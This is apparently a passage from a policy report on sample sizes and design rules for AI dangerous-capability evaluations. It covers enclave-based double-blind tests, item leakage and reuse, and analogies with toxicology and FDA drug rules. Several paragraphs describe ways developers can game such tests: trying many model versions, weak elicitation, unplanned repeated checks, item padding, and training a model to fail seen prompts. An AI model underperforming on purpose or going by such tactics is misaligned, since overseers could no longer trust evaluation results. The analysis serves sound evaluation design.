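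A technical alternative is to put both secrets in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

1. The chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Both sides compare it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to run.
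2. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the items, over encrypted connections.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out confidential parts if an automatic check confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

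Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on 27 August 2026. The prompts came from a reserve held by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Their topics included chemical, biological and nuclear hazards and cyberattacks. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent AI auditing, graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts.

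Trask and colleagues put the extra computing cost at under 5 percent, which would add less than $1,550 to a $31,000 run. They do not report how many prompts they used, so the pilot does not show whether an enclave test could detect a particular effect.

The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. An enclave protects secrets as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together to break it, but here the cloud company also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering work, so the evaluators could not inspect everything. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but a government with classified weapons questions probably should not. The government could use another company's computers, though the developer would then have to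 trust that company with its model.

Size is another obstacle. The pilot ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many working together. A cyber range would also have to fit inside the protected system, because any commands the agent sent outside it would reveal the test items.

Even a tiny test takes people time to arrange. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial run with AISI and Anthropic that used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that was computing time. If the test involved real secrets, lawyers and security staff would need far longer. Legal agreements and code review were also the main bottleneck in the later pilot.

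CAISI signed an agreement in March 2026 with OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated both pilots. The two organizations will research ways to test AI systems while keeping the models, data or test items confidential, including for national security reasons, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). This is a research agreement, so it doesn't commit any developer to a test.

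### How much does each run give away?

An enclave hides the questions, but a developer that can submit many versions of a model still learns which one happens to get the most favorable score. On a dangerous-capability test, that would be the lowest score. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading developer tried 27 private versions on a public chatbot ranking and published the best.

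Suppose 27 versions of a model all have a true success rate of 50 percent, which is the threshold. On a 150-item test with a 5 percent error rate, a version passes if it gets 64 or fewer answers right. If the versions' results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 70 percent. The real chance would be lower, because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right, but it could still be well above 5 percent.

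The simplest answer is to allow one scored attempt per release. If developers need more, the public body can make each attempt harder to pass by dividing the 5 percent error rate among the attempts. With ten attempts, this would nearly double the number of items needed, as it does for ten separate rule-out claims. A shared set could include the extra items more easily than a developer's own test could.

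The public body can also report less. A developer learns much less from a pass or fail than from an exact score, and it learns the most from a breakdown by topic. Statisticians have studied the general problem as reuse of holdout data, meaning data set aside to check a result. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that people can safely reuse such data many more times if the holder adds random noise to the answers and reveals new information only when results on the holdout data differ from results on the users' own data. However, noise as large as the chance error in the score makes the test only as precise as one with half as many items.

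Drawing a fresh sample for each run limits the damage if questions leak. If the public body had 620 items and drew 150 at random for each model, one run would expose 24 percent of the set. A developer that secretly recorded three runs would collect about 56 percent. Sampling therefore slows the exposure but does not make logging harmless. It also makes two models harder to compare, because they no longer answer the same questions.

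### One leak, one blind spot

A leak from a shared test set would damage every developer's evidence, not just one developer's, as a leak from a private set would. A leaked biology or chemistry set could also give an attacker a collection of expert advice.

MLCommons keeps some prompts away from every model, which suggests a way to detect leaks. If a model does much better on prompts that earlier models have seen than on the reserved ones, someone has probably trained it on the seen prompts. If it does much worse on the seen prompts, someone may have trained it to fail or refuse them. But with 150 prompts of each kind, the comparison has 80 percent power only for gaps of about 16 percentage points or more, so it would miss a small leak. Each check also uses up part of the reserve.

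Splitting the items among separate teams would reduce how much one careless or dishonest person could reveal. It would also bring in more perspectives, since items from one source tend to reflect a single point of view. Suppose any single team has a 20 percent chance of overlooking an important route to a weapon. If five developers commission tests independently, the chance that all five overlook it is about 0.03 percent, and one that finds it can warn the others. If they all use a shared set from one team, the chance that every developer misses it is 20 percent.

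Real teams read the same literature and consult some of the same experts, so the five developers would not be that independent. Still, the example is a good reason to use a shared set alongside developers' own tests. A developer that dropped its own tests after passing the government's would save money but lose a second opinion.

Errors in the answer key would spread in the same way. A developer with a surprising result could not check the secret questions for mistakes. The public body could let a few outside specialists with security clearance review disputed questions, and could release harmless questions after retiring them.

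Cybersecurity items would need to be retired often, since even expert-level tasks can go out of date within about a year. Replacing half of a 620-item set each year would cost $620,000 at the lower price and $2.1 million at the higher, or 6 to 21 percent of CAISI's budget. Spreading the cost over several developers makes this more realistic. A public body that needs new bids and security checks for every batch might still be too slow, so a standing group of writers would work better than one large contract every few years.

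### Can governments be trusted with the items?

A good set of hacking tasks could also help someone carry out real attacks. If a task relies on an unrepaired software flaw, the agency holding it has to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret so that the test still works. An agency that also carries out cyber operations has a further reason to keep the flaw secret. It might also want early access to a powerful model for its own use.

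This worry is hard to dismiss in the United States, because the NSA's director decides which models count as covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. But they work closely with the same defence agencies, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting a government that wanted to use the knowledge for attack.

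Test sets for biology and chemistry also pose a diplomatic problem. International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and a secret government collection of the hardest steps in making them could look like a weapons programme to other countries. Using harmless stand-in tasks or letting allied scientists inspect the set would reduce that suspicion.

Putting a civilian body in charge would separate testing from cyber operations, but it would not guarantee independence. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. Closer ties might bring the centre more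 money, but a government that wants its AI companies to succeed could be tempted to soften a bad result or leave it unpublished. Either would be harder to hide if two governments ran the same test items.

Most countries could not build a set like this alone. Some want to learn from those that can. In April, Britain's technology secretary spoke of working with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Members of the International Network could each contribute items in the fields they know best and share the results, and if they used enclaves, they would not have to show one another the questions.

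Outside researchers would be harder to include. A university team could write items for the set, as outside organisations supply data to AITE, but it could not check a secret test's conclusions without seeing the other items. The public body could invite outsiders to run their own tests on the same models, and publish whether the results agreed. Outsiders might also test for problems the public body would miss. In the Gemini pilot, Singapore's institute tested for harmful content in a Singaporean context, which an American or British team could easily have overlooked.

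## Should a rule fix the item count, the detectable effect or the consequence of an unclear result?

If a model answers 16 of the 40 laboratory questions correctly, the upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 54 percent, so the developer cannot rule out a rate above a 50 percent threshold. A regulator could prepare for such a result by setting a minimum number of items, say 150. It could instead require a detectable effect, for example an 80 percent chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is 10 percentage points below the threshold. Or it could treat every model as over the threshold until the developer's test rules that out.

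| Rule | What the developer does after scoring 16 out of 40 | Status of the model in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| At least 150 items | Writes 110 more questions and completes the test | Not specified |
| 80 percent chance of clearing a model 10 points below the threshold | Plans a test with about 153 independent items | Not specified |
| Over the threshold until a test excludes it | Applies the stronger safeguards, holds the model back or runs a more precise test | Over the threshold |

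An item floor and a detectable-effect rule set requirements only for the test. Suppose the developer writes the extra questions and the model gets 69 of 153 right, or 45 percent. The test now satisfies both rules, but the upper bound is still about 52 percent, and neither rule determines what happens to the model.

### A minimum number of items

If a rule sets a minimum number of test items, an official can check compliance by counting. Developers can budget for the minimum, it is the same for every company, and nobody has to agree on assumptions about the model.

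But a developer can meet a minimum item count without learning much. It could write each of its 40 questions in four versions and report 160 items. If the versions were as alike as the school mathematics variants that Qiu studied, the 160 items would provide only about as much information as 50 independent ones. If the developer treated all 160 as independent, a model that scored 40 percent would appear to have an upper bound of about 47 percent, which is below the threshold. The correct upper bound is about 53 percent.

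Padding can also change the score. If a model solves 24 of 40 questions and the developer adds 110 that no current model can solve, the score falls from 60 to 16 percent. Easy questions are more useful for hiding an improvement over the last model. A new model that solves 6 more of the 40 questions has gained 15 points, but if both models also solve 110 added easy questions, the gain shrinks to 4 points. A regulator could prevent some of this by setting the minimum in effective items and reviewing their difficulty, though this would take its staff much more work than counting questions.

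A minimum of 150 questions also wastes effort on weak models. Five failures in a row on representative questions are enough to exclude a 50 percent success rate, so the other 145 are not needed for that claim.

Toxicologists have used a minimum group size for decades. For studies of whether a chemical causes cancer, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, recommends at least 50 animals of each sex in each group, with three doses and a control group. A study normally lasts 24 months and uses at least 400 animals, or 800 if the laboratory tests both rats and mice. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the same group size into a regulation and added that a negative result is valid only if at least half the animals in every group are alive at the end.

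That condition is there because the starting number of animals can overstate the evidence. If none of 50 animals develops a tumour, the upper bound on the tumour rate is 5.8 percent. If only 25 of them live long enough to develop one, the upper bound is 11.3 percent.

Toxicologists also treat positive and negative results differently. Guidance from a British advisory body, the Committee on Carcinogenicity's *Hazard Identification and Characterisation* (2018), repeats the principle that assessors should not ignore a positive result from an inadequate study, even though they cannot assess a negative one. A floor for dangerous-capability tests should work the same way. A model that solves 35 of the 40 laboratory questions is almost certainly over the threshold, and the developer shouldn't be able to delay safeguards until it has written 110 more questions.

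Every known human carcinogen that researchers have tested adequately has caused cancer in at least one animal species, according to *Moving forward in carcinogenicity assessment*, a European workshop report. The report also notes that the OECD design for the animal test has hardly changed since 1981, even though its statistical weakness is well known. *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis* calls limited power a major shortcoming. If no control animals develop tumours, a chemical must cause tumours in about 13 percent of animals for a group of 50 to have an 80 percent chance of showing a significant excess. Fox (1978), in *Carcinogenicity Testing*, relayed a pathologist's estimate that the standard test normally detects an increase of 3 percent or more. That seems optimistic for a group of 50, where a 3 percent increase would mean one or two extra animals with tumours.

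Laboratories compensate for small groups by giving some animals the highest dose they can tolerate. *Toxicity Testing in the 21st Century* objects that such doses often cause damage that lower ones would not, which makes the results hard to interpret. Manuppello and Willett (2008), in *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay's Flaws*, consider false alarms a bigger problem than missed carcinogens. They reviewed more than 500 tests by the US National Toxicology Program. Of the 259 substances that caused cancer in at least one group of animals, the programme later classified only 89 as known or probable human carcinogens. That gap is large, although both authors worked for the animal rights group PETA and a substance without that classification may still be harmful.

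Their letter replied to Huff, Jacobson and Davis (2008), who worried in *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens* that these tests miss carcinogens. Most of the tests start several weeks after birth and stop after two years. Huff and colleagues proposed exposing the animals from the womb until 30 months of age or natural death. A laboratory that starts testing after birth can use enough animals and still miss a chemical that does its damage before birth.

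### A required detectable effect

Under a detectable-effect rule, a developer can use a short test to look for a large effect and needs a long one only to look for a small effect.

Low power mostly hurts the developer when the developer makes a rule-out claim, but it hurts the public when the developer relies on finding no significant difference between a new model and the last one, or between people with and without the model. A regulator with limited staff should therefore check the power of those comparisons first.

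The rule requires someone to choose the smallest effect of concern, and it also lets a developer choose assumptions that justify a small test. Suppose the rule requires an 80 percent chance of clearing the model at its expected success rate. A developer that forecasts a rate of 25 percent can justify a test of only 23 items. If the true rate is 40 percent, the test will clear the model only about a quarter of the time, and the developer can attribute the inconclusive result to an honest forecasting mistake. Such mistakes happen. Active Site expected nearly three times as many unaided novices to succeed in its laboratory trial as did.

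A regulator could fix the main assumptions itself, or look at the confidence interval after the test. The interval uses the observed results rather than a forecast, although the analyst still has to estimate how similar the items are.

Drug regulators have used a limit of this kind since 2005. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat measured on an electrocardiogram, and this can lead to a dangerous rhythm called torsade de pointes. Regulators and drug companies agreed on a common test through ICH, an international council that harmonises drug rules, in *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), usually known as E14. A company typically gives the drug to healthy volunteers and compares their QT intervals with those of people on a placebo. The study is negative if the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the drug's largest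 average effect is below 10 milliseconds.

The limit has a medical basis. Drugs that lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause the dangerous rhythm, and ruling out an effect of 10 milliseconds gives reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5. E14 sets no minimum number of volunteers.

The study should also include a positive control, a drug known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the researchers fail to detect that drug's effect, then finding no effect from the new drug is only weak evidence that it has none. Where it is safe, they should also test the new drug at well above the highest normal dose. The equivalent in a dangerous-capability test would be giving the new model more computing time than an attacker would be likely to use.

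ICH states that a positive study does not by itself imply that the drug causes dangerous heart rhythms. After a positive result, the company has to take more ECGs in later trials but can continue developing the drug. Companies therefore have less reason to dispute a borderline result than if it ended the drug's development.

Because the rule set a limit instead of a number of participants, companies could save money by finding better methods. The original method compared average heartbeats at each time point. A newer analysis uses how the length of the interval changes with the amount of drug in the blood. *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) reviewed 424 study reports submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found that the newer analysis cut the median number of participants by 35 to 67 percent, depending on the study design. A fixed minimum number of participants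 would have prevented most of that reduction.

Regulators also began accepting studies without a positive control if the company had tested at least twice the highest exposure expected in patients. A similar approach could be useful for AI capabilities that no existing system has, which have no positive control. An evaluator could give the model substantial hints, which would make a failure more reassuring. However, nobody can measure how hints affect a model's performance as reliably as pharmacologists can measure how a drug's effect changes with dose.

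The trade publication Applied Clinical Trials put the price of one of the original studies at $2 million to $4 million and estimated that using data from early drug trials could save more than 80 percent. The larger expense came afterwards. Bouvy and Koopmanschap modelled the effect of E14 on one antipsychotic drug and estimated that it cost €2.4 million for each sudden cardiac death prevented, mostly because patients needed ECG monitoring. The rule still did not look worthwhile when they varied several assumptions.

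Ji and colleagues report that no drug has left the US market because of torsade de pointes since the FDA adopted the guidelines. Companies have also become better at avoiding molecules that are likely to cause it, perhaps partly because of E14. Ji and colleagues mention a worry that some companies abandoned promising drugs for the same reason. So the rule probably prevented the harm it targeted, but it was expensive for at least some drugs.

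Agreement on 10 milliseconds was possible because doctors had seen which drugs caused the rhythm and how far each lengthened the interval. AI regulators have no comparable record linking test scores to attacks. They can still set a smallest effect of concern, but it will depend much more on judgement.

### Over the threshold until a test excludes it

Anthropic's policy already worked this way in May 2025. It required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards that month without having determined that the model needed them.

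About three months before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could still say that its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter safeguards. But Opus 4 did clearly better on the main tests, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out needing them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the specific concern was that a novice terrorist could make a far more destructive weapon than would otherwise be possible. When the company was unsure, he said, "we want to bias towards caution". Anthropic reserved the right to relax the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. In 2026 it made the same choice about the CB-1 safeguards for Claude Mythos 5.1.

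The burden of caution depends on the safeguards. Anthropic trained classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers required a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company also had more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Accepting this burden to avoid a mistake about biological weapons seems reasonable for a large company selling access to a model. A small company might find the security controls alone unaffordable.

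The burden of proof gives developers a reason to pay for precision. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40 percent. The 40-item test would clear it about 32 percent of the time, and a 150-item test about 77 percent of the time. At $2,000 per item, the longer test costs an extra $220,000, so it is worth buying if the safeguards would cost the developer more than about $490,000. A developer that already runs the safeguards for its other models would save much less by clearing this one and might reasonably decide against the longer test.

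That would leave the public protected but less well informed. The developer would still need good tests for the next threshold. When Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, it also had to rule out the need for even more advanced ones. As models improve, a developer that takes precautions at one threshold faces the same sample size problem at the next, where suitable items are harder to write.

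This rule mainly penalizes harmless models. If "harmless" means anything below the threshold, some harmless models will always be too close to it for a test to clear them. The rule would be harshest on developers that let anyone download their models. For them, an unclear result could amount to a ban on release, because users can remove a classifier from a model they run themselves.

The rule also gives developers more reason to want a low score, which they could get by testing the model with poor tools or too little computing time. The regulator would therefore need to check the elicitation as well as the interval. Developers could also cheat by testing repeatedly. Suppose a developer checks the result after 40 items and, if the model isn't cleared, checks again at 150 without having planned for both checks. A model exactly at the threshold then has about a 7 percent chance of passing instead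 of 5 percent.

### How the FDA limited doubts about diabetes drugs

The FDA put a similar burden on drug companies in 2008. Some treatments for type 2 diabetes lowered blood sugar but seemed to harm the heart. An analysis of 42 trials, for example, suggested that rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43 percent. Companies had usually collected too little data to determine whether a drug harmed the heart. According to the FDA's *Background Document* (2018), the early trials of three other diabetes drugs had recorded only 18, 38 and 40 cardiovascular events.

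In its 2008 guidance *Diabetes Mellitus*, the FDA asked companies to compare events such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths between patients on a new diabetes drug and a control group. Before applying for approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was still above 1.3, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The guidance was formally nonbinding, but the FDA had legal power to require the later trial.

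The limits determine how many events a trial needs. For two equal groups, a drug that makes no difference and a 90 percent chance of success, the approximate number is

events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln R)²

where R is the ratio to exclude. Excluding 1.8 takes about 122 events, and excluding 1.3 takes about 610. The trial of semaglutide that set out to exclude 1.8 planned for at least 122 events. It recruited 3,297 patients, all with cardiovascular disease or early signs of it, because healthier patients would have taken longer to produce the events.

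The FDA also warned that an observed ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even if the upper bound was below the limit of 1.8. A rule for AI models would need a similar provision because, with enough items, a model could score 48 percent and still have an upper bound below 50 percent. Officials might not want to relax all safeguards on a model so close to the threshold.

By 2018, companies had completed eight trials under the guidance. None found an increased risk of the main cardiovascular events, and some found that the drug reduced it. The three drugs with 18 to 40 events in their early trials now had between 621 and 1,302. The trials also found possible harms they were not mainly designed to detect, including two that smaller trials would probably have missed: more hospital stays for heart failure with one drug and more amputations with another.

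This evidence was expensive. *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure* reports that one conventional trial with more than 14,000 diabetic patients cost nearly $250 million. Eight trials at that price would cost about $2 billion, but some of the eight were much smaller.

After the run of clean results, the agency changed its approach. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft, withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed minimum numbers of patients instead:

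- at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug in late-stage trials (one patient-year is one patient taking it for a year)
- at least 1,500 patients on the drug for a year, and 500 for two years
- at least 500 patients with moderate or severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over the age of 65

These minimums are suited to finding unexpected harms. If a side effect never appears in 4,000 patient-years, its rate is probably below about 1 in 1,300 a year. The minimums are less useful for ruling out a small increase in a common problem. If one patient in 100 has a heart attack or stroke each year, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and as many in a control group would produce about 80 events. Even if those events were split equally between the groups, the upper bound on the risk ratio would be about 1.55, which is above the old limit of 1.3. The FDA kept the option of requiring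 enough events to rule out a meaningful risk when there was a specific reason for concern.

AI regulators could copy the move from strict limits to minimum numbers, but only after a similar record of clean results. Even then, the record would be weaker evidence, because a new model is often more capable than earlier ones. Eight clean results for older models would be little evidence that the ninth could not help someone build a weapon.

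The two-step limit may be more useful. A regulator might let a developer release a model once a test excluded a 60 percent success rate, provided that a longer test later excluded 50 percent. The result of 16 out of 40 would be enough for release. But this only makes sense if the extra risk in the meantime is tolerable and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. The same is true of human uplift trials that finish after a release.

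### Asking for no more testing than the risk justifies

In the European Union, a regulator that demanded 150 items would have to consider whether the demand was proportionate. In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, published in *Science* in February 2026, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues explain how this principle of EU law might apply to AI testing. Several of them work at the AI Office, but the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) says the article does not commit the Office to anything.

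A required test must be suitable, meaning it provides useful information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the danger and scientifically rigorous. The test must also be necessary, so the regulator cannot demand a burdensome test if a lighter one would be equally informative. Finally, it must be balanced, meaning its burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

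A uniform floor of 150 items could easily fail the necessity test. If a model has failed all 20 of 20 good questions, requiring 130 more would add a lot of work when the conclusion is already clear. A detectable-effect rule fits better, because the developer can choose the cheapest test that is precise enough. The burden-of-proof rule would impose safeguards after an unclear test, which would need its own justification. Mougan and colleagues discuss when a regulator may require a test but do not address this question.

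The burden on the developer includes money, computing, staff time, interference with its business and having to give access to sensitive parts of the model. Officials should consider the company's size and whether it created the difficulty itself. A company that left two days for testing before a launch would have a weak argument that a two-week test was excessive.

To keep the burden down, Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to costlier ones if the results are unclear, suggest a higher risk or are close to the maximum score. Here is how that might work for the laboratory questions:

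1. The developer first gives the model 10 questions with helpful hints. If it solves none or only one, the developer stops and makes the rule-out claim. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would pass this stage only about 1 percent of the time.
2. If the model solves two or more, the developer gives it 150 new questions without hints. The pass mark for this stage must limit the chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold to about 4 percent, so that the total stays within 5 percent.
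3. If the result is still unclear, the developer applies the safeguards or moves on to more realistic tests, such as long agent tasks or a human uplift trial. A further chance to clear the model would need its own share of the 5 percent, set aside at the start.

A weak model that solves 5 percent of hinted questions would pass the first stage about 91 percent of the time. Its developer would usually pay for 10 questions instead of 150, or $20,000 instead of $300,000 at the lower price. A model that solves 40 percent of hinted questions would pass the first stage only about 5 percent of the time, so most models this capable would go on to the longer test.

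Mougan and colleagues argue that evaluators should continue until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. When balancing the burden against the benefits, they give considerable weight to the precautionary principle, which is part of EU law. Their approach therefore works partly like a burden-of-proof rule, since a developer cannot escape further testing by producing an unclear result.

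But "confident enough" needs a definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, report that the Commission insisted that makers of medical devices reduce risks "as far as possible" without considering cost. The organisations that certify devices complained that nobody knew where to stop, and some consultants told clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. The paper concerns the draft Act's rules for high-risk systems, but an open-ended duty to keep testing could cause the same problem. Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour a standard of reasonableness, with open reasoning about costs and benefits and detailed guidance from regulators. For a dangerous-capability test, the guidance could specify the threshold, the allowed error and when a developer may stop testing and accept the safeguards.

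### A large test of the wrong tasks

A bigger test can make a wrong conclusion more likely. Suppose the laboratory questions cover only troubleshooting, but 40 percent of the help an attacker needs is with planning. The model solves 30 percent of the troubleshooting tasks and 90 percent of the planning tasks. Its overall success rate is 54 percent, which is above the threshold, but the test measures only the 30 percent rate on troubleshooting. The developer would wrongly clear the model about 80 percent of the time with 40 questions and more than 99.9 percent of the time with 150.

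Kaur argues that a clean result on one set of tasks puts no limit on the harm rate for a different set, unless there is reason to think the two are related. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. Most of the real requests were ordinary, so this comparison does not show that the test prompts differ from what attackers ask. Kaur found no large public collection of real attack requests to compare them with, and considers building one more urgent than making the existing tests longer.

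This is a good argument against using an item floor alone, since a developer with a fixed budget would be tempted to spend it on many cheap questions instead of a few relevant ones. It is a weaker argument for leaving tests small. The 40-item test in the example is wrong for the same reason as the 150-item one, and it gives the right answer 20 percent of the time only by chance. Even if the tasks were perfect, 40 would be too few to clear a model that solved 40 percent.

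A regulator should therefore ask about the tasks before it asks about their number. The developer could explain how each type of item relates to a real route to harm, and have an outside specialist look for missing steps. A positive control would help too, but only if the reference model's abilities resemble the ones an attacker would use. In the example, a reference model that was good at troubleshooting would pass the check even though the test had no planning tasks.

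The FDA's 2020 draft sets minimum numbers for older patients and those with kidney or heart disease, so a company can't reach the total with only healthy volunteers. A rule for AI models could similarly require a minimum number of items for each stage of an attack. This would reduce the precision at each stage unless the test became longer. If a developer spread 150 items evenly over five stages, each stage would have 30, and the developer could rule out a 50 percent success rate at a stage only if the model got 10 or fewer right.
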